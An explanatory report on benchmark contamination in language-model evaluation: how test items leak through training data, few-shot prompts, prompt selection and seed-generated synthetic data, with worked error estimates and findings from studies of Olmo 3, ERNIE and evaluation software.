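# Benchmark contamination from training, few-shot and seed examples taken from the evaluation source, and how to report results when accuracy cannot be tested

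## What goes wrong when examples come from the same source as the test?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. It has a set of items (questions or tasks, each with an answer or a check for scoring it) and a rule that turns the results into a number, usually accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, became so prominent that chief executives quoted their scores on it to shareholders, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recalls in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds to the definition that the items stand for some wider task or ability. This matters most here because hardly anyone cares about those particular 14,042 questions, and people read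 the score as evidence about questions that nobody has put to the model yet.

That reading depends on a condition: the items must not have helped to make the model, or to prepare it for the test.

### Why the test items have to be new

Developers traditionally divide their data into three parts, called splits. They fit the model to the training split, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the answers. They use the validation split to make choices such as when to stop fitting or which of several versions to keep. They don't use the test split until the model is final. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act divides data in much the same way, and describes testing data as data for an "independent evaluation".

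A test score is a reliable estimate of a model's accuracy on a larger collection of problems only if the test items had no influence on the model. Suppose a model would get a share *p* of the collection right. Its score on *n* problems drawn at random will land near *p*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model with a true accuracy of 60% and a test of 500 items, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the score falls between 56% and 64% roughly 19 times in 20. This calculation does not apply to a lookup table built from the 500 answers. The table scores 100%, but its accuracy on all other problems may be zero, and a reader could not tell this from the score.

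The influence can be much weaker than that. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) borrows a cartoon about jelly beans: if you test enough colours for a link with acne, one will eventually look statistically significant by chance. Similarly, a developer who tries a thousand versions of a model on the same test items and keeps the best has selected partly for luck. This is why developers use a separate validation split to choose between versions.

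In practice, researchers routinely broke this rule by putting test sets on the internet and reusing them for years, and it did surprisingly little damage. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, cite work in which image classifiers kept almost the same ranking on new pictures as on the much-used ImageNet benchmark, although Hardt's essay points out that their accuracy figures did not carry over. But those classifiers had all learned from the same known training split. A language model learns from a vast crawl of the web, which may include the test items and their answers, and whoever evaluates it usually has no way to know what was in the crawl.

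### Three ways in

An invented case makes the routes easier to see. A schoolbook publisher owns an archive of 3,000 arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. Researchers draw 500 of them at random and make a benchmark. The archive is then the *evaluation source*: the pool of items, or the underlying material, from which a benchmark's test items come. One of the 500 goes: a bakery fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls; how many are left? (73.)

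The most obvious way for test items to reach a model is through its training data. A teacher posts the bakery problem and its solution on a forum, a crawler collects the forum, and a model trains on the crawl. Something similar happened to Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in one of the datasets used in the later stages of Olmo 3's training. The Olmo team had screened their data for test items and had reported results on ZebraLogic. They have since fixed the error.

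Contamination can also enter through the prompt, even when the model's training data is clean. Evaluators often put a few solved problems, called *few-shot examples*, before the real question to show the model what kind of answer they want. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) followed the settings of a popular public leaderboard, using five examples for MMLU and 25 for ARC, a set of school science questions. If an evaluator picks the examples from the publisher's archive, they show the model what archive problems look like. If she picks them from the 500 test questions without removing them from the test, the prompt may contain the answer to the question the model is being asked.

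Generated training data can also carry contamination. A developer who is short of training problems might show twenty to a language model, or to hired writers, and ask for 50,000 more like them. If those twenty *seed examples* came from the archive, the 50,000 will carry its patterns, and some may be lightly altered benchmark problems, though a search for the original 500 might find nothing. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that deleting the exact questions can leave paraphrases, solution fragments and synthetic data in training. Seed examples can also cause problems on the test side. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) advises benchmark builders to check for contamination when they use a language model to write test items.

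Contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, according to *Measuring what Matters*. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks spread quickly through code repositories, forums and derivative datasets. A developer who scrapes the web at scale will collect copies without looking for them.

### When exposure counts as contamination

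*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) opens by comparing two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through every question and the other after seeing the answer key. The paper sorts contamination into five types by the safeguard that each defeats. Following the paper's test, this report uses *contamination* to mean exposure to test items, or to information about their answers, that lets a model score by some means other than the ability the score is supposed to show, so prior exposure alone is not enough.

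Contamination is therefore partly a question about effects, which searching the training data cannot settle. A model may store an item without using it when answering. *Excess Separability* (2026) takes this distinction between storing and using from earlier experiments by Magar and Schwartz. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) ask whether one verbatim appearance among 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) gives a model an unfair advantage. They propose judging each definition of contamination by whether models do better on the items it flags. By that standard, even a single appearance was worth counting.

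Other writers use "contamination" more broadly. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applies it to any overlap between a benchmark and a model's training data, including overlap with the benchmark's own training split. Whether such overlap should count as contamination depends on how similar the training material is to the test.

### Same item, reworded item, same source

*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of closeness. One is an exact copy, where the bakery problem itself appears in the training data.

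A reworded copy of a test item might read, "A nursery plants 14 rows of 12 seedlings and frost kills 95. How many survive?" The calculation is the same as in the original. Spiesberger and colleagues call an item a *semantic duplicate* if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This includes a more general problem if the same method solves both. Filters that look for shared strings of words tend to miss semantic duplicates.

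A same-source item is a different problem from the same archive. For example, a cyclist who rides for 3 hours at 18 kilometres an hour and then for 2 hours at 12 travels 78 kilometres. Knowing this doesn't reveal how many rolls the bakery has left. But suppose the archive's problems nearly always take two or three steps, end in a whole number and never include unnecessary figures. A model trained on the 2,500 problems outside the test will learn these patterns along with the arithmetic, and the patterns will help it on the 500 test problems. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral (that is, trained the finished model further) and found that items at all three degrees of closeness raised accuracy, although the gain from same-source items was far larger on one benchmark than on the other.

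Nobody defends training on exact or reworded copies of the test. People do disagree about same-source items, and both sides have a decent case.

The argument for allowing examples from the same source as the test is that training splits exist to provide them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World*, a critique of general-purpose benchmarks by Raji and colleagues, defines a benchmark as including test data and sometimes training data, and for decades researchers trained every competing model on the supplied training set before testing it. Some benchmarks need training and test examples to share a source. *GDPevo* (2026) measures whether AI agents improve with experience of business tasks, so each of its groups puts five training tasks and five test tasts in one shared business environment. If the two sets had nothing in common, the training tasks would teach an agent nothing useful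 for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also argue that preparing a model for the kind of task in a test is not malpractice. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at an altitude of 2,340 metres, where runners who had trained at altitude had an edge. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and everyone took it up.

The problem arises when only one of the models being compared has had this preparation. Suppose model A trained on the other 2,500 archive problems and scores 78%, while model B never saw the archive and scores 70%. By the sampling argument above, A's 78% is a fair estimate of how it will do on *new problems from this archive*. It does not show that A is better at word problems in general, or that A would beat B on another publisher's book.

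There is good evidence that this happens with real models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared language models from before and after November 2023 and found that the newer ones did better on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computing. That lead almost disappeared when the researchers stopped listing lettered options and instead took the completion each model rated most likely as its answer. On ARC and the common-sense test HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice. The newer models' advantage seems to have come more from skill at multiple-choice questions than from greater knowledge. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists training on a benchmark's formats, as well as its contents, as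 a reason why a score may overstate performance on unseen data.

Spiesberger and colleagues studied the same problem by training models on copies of half a benchmark. Accuracy often rose on the other half too, but mostly did not rise on related benchmarks. The related benchmarks were imperfect comparisons (the model scored near chance on one of them), so this is only suggestive evidence that such gains are narrow.

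Sculley and colleagues would hold language models to a stricter standard, under which no test item may be too similar to anything the model has seen before. Same-source training fails that standard by definition. But training splits were built for a different purpose. Training on this year's problems doesn't undermine an estimate of how a model will do on next year's problems from the same publisher, though it does undermine a comparison of how well two models reason, unless both trained on those problems.

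### Inflated accuracy and untestable accuracy

*Inflation* is the reported accuracy minus the accuracy the same model would have had without the exposure. No one can observe the second figure directly, but it can often be estimated. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 word problems, or 80%. A search of its training data finds 120 of the problems, and the model solved 110 of those. It solved 290 of the remaining 380, the *clean subset*, or 76.3%. Singh and colleagues call the gap between the two percentages, here 3.7 points, the estimated performance gain. This estimate may be wrong because the search could have missed reworded copies, or because the 120 problems may have been easier to begin with.

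If the search turns up all 500, the clean subset is empty. In the Olmo 3 training data they searched, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. The model may have gained little from the duplicates, so its MBPP score may be only slightly inflated or not inflated at all, but we can't check this with the existing items. Accuracy is *untestable* when no unexposed items with trusted answers remain, even if the score happens to be about right.

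Chai and colleagues argue that filtering out contaminated items becomes unreliable once contamination is moderate or severe, because every detector misses some. Suppose a detector catches 90% of exposed items and never flags a clean one. If 50 of the 500 word problems have leaked, filtering leaves 455 items, of which 5 are exposed. If 450 have leaked, it leaves the 50 clean items and 45 exposed ones, so nearly half of the supposedly clean subset is contaminated. With a closed model, the evaluator cannot search the training data at all, and Angulo and colleagues think exposure should then often be recorded as "unknown".

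The solution is to get new items. That's fairly easy for school arithmetic, since a competent teacher can write 500 problems and check the answers. In other fields, the answers are harder to get. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark built from published case reports. Even if the benchmark never leaks, the reports are already on the web, and a question writer who needs a documented diagnosis to mark answers against has to use similar reports.

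## How do examples in the prompt contaminate a few-shot test?

Evaluators contaminate a few-shot test when they leave a scored item among the examples, let a search tool fetch one, or try many prompts on the test and keep the one that scores best. Contamination in the prompt should be the easiest kind to catch, because a few-shot prompt contains perhaps five solved problems and the evaluator can read them, while a training crawl runs to trillions of words and usually belongs to someone else. But reading the prompt won't show how much the model was trained on the task. If that training was extensive, five more examples hardly matter, and the result isn't really few-shot.

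### A scored item in its own prompt

Suppose a model's true accuracy on a 250-item benchmark is 60%. The evaluator picks three of the items as few-shot examples, puts them in the prompt with their answers, and then scores the model on all 250. When the model is tested on one of those three, the prompt already contains the answer.

Without the answers in the prompt, the model would get 1.8 of the three items right on average. If it copies them every time, it gets all three right. Each of the three therefore adds 0.4 of a correct answer on average, so the score rises by 3 × 0.4 / 250 = 0.0048, or about 0.5 percentage points. The other 247 items are uncontaminated, because for them the three examples work like examples from a training split. Scoring only those 247 brings the expected score back to 60%.

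Half a point is small next to the standard error, which is 3.1 points for a test of this size. But the overlap always raises the score, and it raises weaker models' scores more. The same three items add 0.84 points for a model with 30% accuracy and only 0.12 for one with 90%, so the two look slightly closer than they are.

On a small private test, the effect can be much larger. *The Eval Set Your Prompt Engineers Turned Into Production Few-Shots* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes engineers who copy test cases into their product's prompt because the model used to fail them. Suppose they copy 10 of a test's 50 cases. Since the model had failed all ten, the score may rise by 20 points. If the model's accuracy were 60%, ten cases picked at random would include about four failures, so copying them would add only about 8 points.

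These sums are for the worst case, in which the model always copies the answer. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) tested text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with a single example in each prompt. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, the model scored 12.3% when the example was a different problem and 64.3% when it was the problem being scored. So it still got more than a third of the problems wrong when the prompt contained the answer. A current model would probably copy more reliably.

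### Where the software gets its examples

Most evaluators leave the choice of examples to software, such as lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used package from the research group EleutherAI. A benchmark's setup can name the split that supplies the examples, but this setting is blank by default, according to the package's *TaskConfig* page. When it is blank, the software looks for a training split and then for a validation split, as the source code on the package's *Task Class* page shows. If the setup names neither, the software takes the examples from the test split and logs a warning that this is "not recommended".

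The harness can keep a scored item out of its own prompt, but the code passes the item to the sampler for exclusion only if the setting for the example split matches the setting for the test split. When nobody has named an example split, its setting is blank while the other is "test", so the sampler receives no item to exclude. Judging from the code, scored items can then end up in their own prompts, and explicitly setting the example split to "test" would prevent this.

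If an evaluator draws five new examples from a 250-item test set for each item, every item has a 2% chance of appearing in its own prompt. On average five items will, which can raise the score of a model with 60% accuracy by up to 0.8 points. Removing those items afterwards is harder than with a fixed prompt, because the evaluator needs a record of which examples went with each item.

This can happen even when a benchmark has a usable training split. The harness's tutorial, *Your First Task*, ends with two complete sample setups, one of them for GSM8K, and both specify only a test split. Neither uses few-shot examples, so there is no overlap. But if someone copied the GSM8K setup and requested five examples, those examples would come from the *test* split, even though GSM8K has thousands of training problems.

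Hugging Face's documentation for its Lighteval software describes a similar search order, with examples taken from the training split, then the validation split, and the evaluation split as a fallback. The source code of Composer, MosaicML's training library, excludes the current item by its position in the dataset. When the examples and test items come from the same split, the lmms-eval code, in a copy on Hugging Face, draws one extra example and then discards the scored item if it was drawn. That check removes only an identical record, so a reworded copy would stay in the prompt.

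Some benchmarks leave evaluators little choice but to take few-shot examples from the test itself. HumanEval, for example, has 164 Python programming problems and no training split. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used three of those problems in its few-shot prompt. The study was looking for leaked test items and left those three out of its count. If an evaluator used such a prompt and scored all 164 problems, the model could copy the three answers, which could add about 0.7 points to a true accuracy of 60%.

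### When a search tool picks the examples

Some systems choose different examples for each question. They convert the question and every problem in a pool into lists of numbers that roughly capture their meaning, then put the few problems closest to the question in the prompt. This often helps, because an example about leftover rolls is more useful for a question about leftover seedlings than an example about cycling speeds.

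Using a search tool to pick examples also turns a small mistake into one that invalidates the test. Suppose the example pool is the schoolbook publisher's archive of 3,000 problems, and the evaluator forgets to remove the 500 test items. If the evaluator draws five examples at random, each test item has a 1 in 600 chance of appearing in its own prompt, so on average this happens to fewer than one of the 500. But a search tool picks the problems closest to the test item, and the closest is the item itself, so all 500 appear in their own prompts with their answers.

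This contamination is reversible because the model hasn't changed. The evaluator can delete the test items from the example pool and run the test again, but this doesn't work when the items were in the training data.

Deleting exact copies may not be enough, though, because the search will then return the next closest problem. For the bakery problem, that could be the nursery problem, which has the same answer. *CLEAN-EVAL* suggests that a near copy can help, but not on every benchmark. When the model had to solve a paraphrased GSM8K problem, its accuracy was 50.7% with the original problem in the prompt and 12.3% with an unrelated example. On MultiArith, also an arithmetic benchmark, the figures were 60% and 35%. But the near copy didn't help on MMLU (57% against 59%), and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, the model did 15 points worse with it. The paraphrasing may have damaged some of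 those questions, since the same model both wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept their meaning.

A near copy of a test question in the prompt isn't always a fault. If a company's customers keep asking the same questions, the system is meant to look up how staff answered before. A fair test then gives it the archive of past answers as it stood before each question arrived. The score applies to the model and the archive together, not to the model alone.

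### Keeping the prompt that scored best

An evaluator can avoid every overlap described so far and still contaminate the test by using it to choose the prompt. Suppose she writes 20 prompts, with different wording or different examples, and tries each on the same 250 items. All 20 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%. Their scores will scatter around 60% with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 250), or 3.1 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring prompt will score about 65.8%, which is 5.8 points above its true accuracy.

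In practice the figure is lower, because all the prompts are tested on the same items. Suppose the model always solves 125 of them, always fails 75, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 50, depending on the prompt. Its accuracy is still 60%, but only those 50 items can make the prompts' scores differ. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the best prompt's score overstates its accuracy by about 2.6 points.

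Removing the examples from the scoring does not correct the bias that comes from choosing the prompt by its test score. If the winning prompt contains five of the 250 test items, dropping them leaves 245 that were also used to choose it, and luck inflates its score on those just as much. The only fix is to score the chosen prompt on items that were not used to choose it.

GPT-3 became famous for picking up tasks from a handful of examples. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) objected that early few-shot researchers had often used many more examples to choose the wording of the prompt and the training settings. The paper called this "tuned" few-shot learning. It argued that researchers with hundreds of labelled examples for comparing prompts could have trained on them instead, so the fair comparison is with methods that use all that data. In *true* few-shot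 learning, researchers use only the few examples for everything, including choosing the prompt.

To see what difference this made, the researchers tested nine language models, ranging from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on LAMA, a benchmark in which models complete factual statements, such as where Dante was born. Each of 41 kinds of fact had about a dozen candidate prompts. The researchers picked prompts using only five examples, mainly by cross-validation, in which they put four examples in the prompt, measured how well the model predicted the fifth, and repeated this with each example held out in turn. Prompts picked this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, and for most model sizes they beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve the results.

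Some of that gap is probably luck, because the best prompt was chosen for its accuracy on held-out items, and its reported accuracy seems to come from the same items, about 120 for each kind of fact. But the earlier results still don't show what someone with only five examples could achieve, because that person couldn't get the luck or the better prompt.

They proposed reporting every prompt considered, counting validation examples as part of the data used, and running the final test once if possible. *FewNLU* (2022) compared selection methods for small datasets and found that repeatedly splitting the examples at random worked better than standard cross-validation.

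Software now often writes the prompts. A prompt optimiser tries a prompt on a working set of items, has a language model revise it in light of the mistakes, and repeats. It can make far more attempts than a person would. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) followed 17 prompts that an optimiser had edited. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the items that guided the edits and by 5.2 on new ones, so about two thirds of the apparent gain carried over to new items. An optimiser can also paste working-set items straight into the prompt. The researchers looked for this in 19 prompts and found none in 16 of them.

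Other projects have had worse results, usually with very small selection sets. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes attempts to improve prompts for checking AI-written clinical notes. New prompts seemed to gain 5 to 7 points on 20 consultations, but the gain disappeared on 47 fresh ones. One candidate had beaten the old prompt on 8 cases and lost on 3, but chance alone produces a split at least that lopsided nearly one time in four. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 out of 24 on the development items but differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones. This is not surprising, because the standard error of a score on 24 items is nearly 10 points.

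Evaluators can still tune prompts, and *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues that they should. Using one unoptimised prompt for every model can be misleading, it argues, because optimising the prompts changes which model performs best. The experiments covered only two optimisation methods, without repeated runs, but the argument is reasonable if the aim is to choose a model for a product whose prompt somebody will tune anyway. It is also compatible with Perez and colleagues' main complaint, because an evaluator can tune a prompt for each model on a validation set, with the same number of attempts for each, before using the test set.

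*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) comes close to this. An optimiser tuned prompts on 24 research tasks, and the researchers then compared the original and winning prompts on 500 tasks that shared no topics with anything the optimiser had used. The average reward (a score combining several quality checks) rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This was less than the gain on the 24 tasks, which the researchers attributed to picking a winner on a small, noisy sample. Keeping the 500 tasks separate allowed them to show that the improvement was real.

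### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a separate pool of examples. If a benchmark has only a test split, its builder can set aside 20 of the 250 items for use in prompts and never score them. This raises the standard error only from 3.1 to 3.2 points. The harness accepts a fixed list of item numbers or examples typed directly into the setup. The evaluator still has to remove any listed items from the scored set. A named example split overrides typed examples, so the evaluator should leave the split blank when typing them in.

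If the examples can't come from a separate pool, the software should exclude each scored item from its own prompt. If a search tool chooses the examples, the software should exclude close copies of the item too. Printing a few dozen finished prompts is a useful check, since a setting that looks right may not do what the evaluator expects. With a log of the examples used for each item, the evaluator can remove any overlap later without rerunning the whole test.

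The prompt should also be final before anyone scores it on the test set. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a strict version of this rule. The researchers measured the old prompt on the held-out consultations before the search began, ran the winning candidate on them once at the end, and would adopt it only if it beat the old prompt there. They adopted no new prompt for either of their two targets, though a rule based on the 20 consultations would have accepted one.

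Publishing a fixed prompt carries a risk. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) lists the test prompt, with its few-shot examples, among the things that can leak into training data. Publishing is still better in most cases, because nobody can check a secret prompt for overlap.

### When the model has already practised the task

These safeguards concern what the evaluator does, so they can't help if the model was trained on thousands of examples of the task. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) gave this problem its name. If a benchmark's *training* examples get into a model's training data, a test with five examples in the prompt no longer measures learning from five examples.

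They couldn't search the training data of most models, so they compared dates. They paired 12 models, from early GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, with 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 pairings, the dataset was older than the model's training data, and in the other 56 it was newer. The majority baseline is the score you get by always giving the most common answer. Models beat it significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt. The researchers also asked the models to produce training examples for each task. In 51 pairings, the dataset was newer and the model produced no examples. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of those.

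One objection is that newer datasets may be harder. Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult and checked that models trained specifically on each dataset did as well on the new datasets as on the old. This partly answers the objection, but a task can be easy to learn from thousands of examples and hard to learn from five. They also found that one GPT-3 update improved results on datasets from before 2021 and worsened them on later ones, which is hard to explain by a general gain in ability.

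The figure of 1 in 51 is weaker evidence than the comparison of old and new datasets. Several of the models couldn't follow an instruction to produce examples, so their failure to do so shows nothing about their training. Many of the open models were also weak and scored near the baseline even on old datasets, so the figure doesn't show that today's models can't do a task they weren't trained on.

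A dataset newer than a model's training data may also be contaminated. GPT-3 models did notably well on FOMC, a dataset of central bank statements that came out after their training data was collected. Its creators had tried it on GPT-3 before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used those queries in later updates.

The amount of practice matters. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen 3 questions in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next question, while the second can treat it as a familiar pattern. For the claim that a model can do school arithmetic, the 10,000 questions are preparation, like the altitude training in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison. But they make it false to say that the model learned the task from five examples.

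Whether the model saw the answers also matters. In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey trained three language models on the text of test items without their labels and compared them with models trained on other text from the same source. Across 25 classification tasks, he found no evidence that training on the test text inflated few-shot scores.

Tests of recent models give much more direct evidence, and they show something worse than practice. Qin and colleagues tested four base models, which have had general training on text but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They gave each model a normal few-shot prompt and let it keep writing after it answered. A base model will then continue in the same format and write more questions. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the benchmark's next questions, in order and with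 the correct answers, though none of them was in the prompt. In one case it reproduced a typo, "examble", from the original HumanEval problem.

The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options and the reference answer. By that standard, the ERNIE model leaked 96% of HumanEval, 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9%, zero and 0.8%, respectively. The high figures show that the ERNIE model's training data was contaminated, and its "few-shot" score on HumanEval was 100%. Low figures don't prove that a model's training data was clean, since the model may have learned from items it doesn't reproduce.

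## What happens when training data is generated from benchmark seeds?

Training data generated from benchmark items can raise a model's score on those items and on the rest of the benchmark. Standard filters catch very little of this data. Qin and colleagues' method lets a base model keep writing until it produces test questions. It would probably miss this data too, because the model may never have seen the original wording.

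### From seed to score

Suppose a developer wants 50,000 arithmetic problems for training and takes 20 seed examples from the schoolbook publisher's archive. One of them, the bakery problem, is also among the 500 test items. She gives it to a language model and asks for problems with the same steps but new names and numbers. One result is "A library buys 18 crates with 15 books each and lends 140 books. How many are left?" The answer is 130. If she generates the same number of problems from each seed, she gets 2,500 variants of each, all with worked solutions.

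Next she runs a filter to remove test items. Such filters usually delete any training text that shares a long enough run of words with the test. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the filters that AI developers have described and found that they looked for runs of 10 to 20 words. For GPT-3, OpenAI used 13. The bakery problem has 17 words: "A bakery fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls. How many are left?" All five of its 13-word runs include the number 12, so if the developer changed only that number, a 13-word filter would find no match. A 10-word filter would compare eight runs, and changing both the 12 and the 95 would leave no match.

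The library problem is even less like the original, and the longest run of words they share is "How many are left". A filter that matched runs that short would catch it, but would also delete every other problem that ends the same way.

So the library problem stays in the training data, along with the other variants. By the time an evaluator gives the model the bakery problem, the model has trained about 2,500 times on multiplying and then subtracting. The developer can truthfully report that her filter found no test items.

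### Rephrased test items

The concern goes back to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned small models on reworded items from three benchmarks and tested them on the originals. A language model did the rewording, retrying whenever an overlap filter still flagged the result. Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36% to 81.1% on HumanEval. In a separate check, a filter that matched ten-word runs caught none of the reworded items.

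This was an extreme case, since the researchers reworded whole test sets on purpose and, for MMLU, trained on them 16 times. But they also found versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, though nobody had planted them there. One is to add up the numbers from 1 to *n*. An exercise that basic could easily have been written without HumanEval, so the match doesn't show where it came from.

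Yang and colleagues found a case within GSM8K that is harder to classify. In one test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. A training problem has the same structure, but with Diane, Alex and Allison and different ages. Yang and colleagues worried that models trained on such pairs would memorise the solution without learning much else, but they left open whether the pair should count as contamination.

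Rewriting text with language models has since become routine. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data a standard component of training. They tested formats such as tutorials, tables and mathematical word problems, then released 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text. Their seeds were web pages rather than benchmark items. But if a page quotes a test question, rewriting may remove the wording that a filter would detect, so it makes sense to filter the pages before rewriting them.

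### What a search of Olmo 3's data found

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's public training data, which included all the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They found the passages closest in meaning to each test item. A language model classified which of these were semantic duplicates, and a second model rechecked the flagged passages.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for every problem in MBPP. They call training on such duplicates *soft contamination*.

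The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and the judge missed some real duplicates. But false positives could also inflate the figures. In a small check against human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 100 unrelated passages 99% of the time (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰). The second check should have removed many of these errors. The results for the single closest passage are stronger evidence than the 100% figure. They still showed a duplicate for 90% of MBPP problems, compared with 28% of CodeForces problems.

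In 63% of 1,150 CodeForces pairs, the duplicate and the test item had different problem statements, but the same algorithm solved both. Only 15% were nearly word-for-word copies, and another 10% were paraphrases in the same language.

Some of these pairs are duplicates only in a loose sense. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same short algorithm solves both once you count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. Thinking of that conversion is arguably the hard part of the MBPP problem, and the duplicate doesn't include it.

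The researchers then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The most effective was GPT-4's, which checks for a shared string of 50 characters and removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. GPT-3's 13-word rule removed 6.1% and 0.1%, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already screened its data, so every duplicate in the study had passed a developer's filter. The published filters would probably do better on raw data, because that screening may have removed the easiest duplicates.

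Comparing meanings works better than comparing words, but Yang and colleagues found that no single similarity threshold suited every subject in MMLU. A threshold low enough to catch rewordings in sociology flagged unrelated questions in abstract algebra. They had more success using similarity only to find candidates and asking GPT-4 to judge them. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller models as judges. On pairs held back from training, these models found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP duplicates, as labelled by a larger judge model.

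### Training on half a test

Finding a duplicate in the training data doesn't show that the model gained from it. To measure the gain, the researchers split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. The benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries from MuSR, in which a model reads a long story and decides which of two suspects committed the murder. The researchers also chose a related benchmark for each, to see whether any gain extended beyond the original. They use the term *shallow generalisation* for a gain that extends to the benchmark's other items but not to related benchmarks.

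The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Similar text" means the passages in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to the benchmark without being duplicates. The reworded rows show the version with the most story changes for MuSR and plain paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

| Benchmark | Trained on | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing extra | – | 66.0 | TrueDetective: 28.3 |
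| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Reworded copies | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | Similar text | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing extra | – | 36.9 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Reworded copies | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Similar text | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | Nothing extra | – | 46.4 | HumanEval: 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Reworded copies | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
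| | Similar text | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model gained more than 20 points on both halves, and training on exact or reworded copies made no difference. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied problems, while reworded copies helped about equally with both halves. Perhaps exact copies made it easier to memorise answers, and reworded ones forced the model to learn a method.

ZebraLogic is an exception to this pattern. Training on exact copies raised accuracy, but paraphrases barely helped, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. The researchers suspect that those puzzles were too different from the test. ZebraLogic is the weakest of the three experiments because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark before the study.

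Some of the MuSR gain may come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning rather than from the duplicates. The model learned from reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for each mystery, and the researchers compared it with a model that had no extra training. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning, accuracy reached about 82% instead of 87%.

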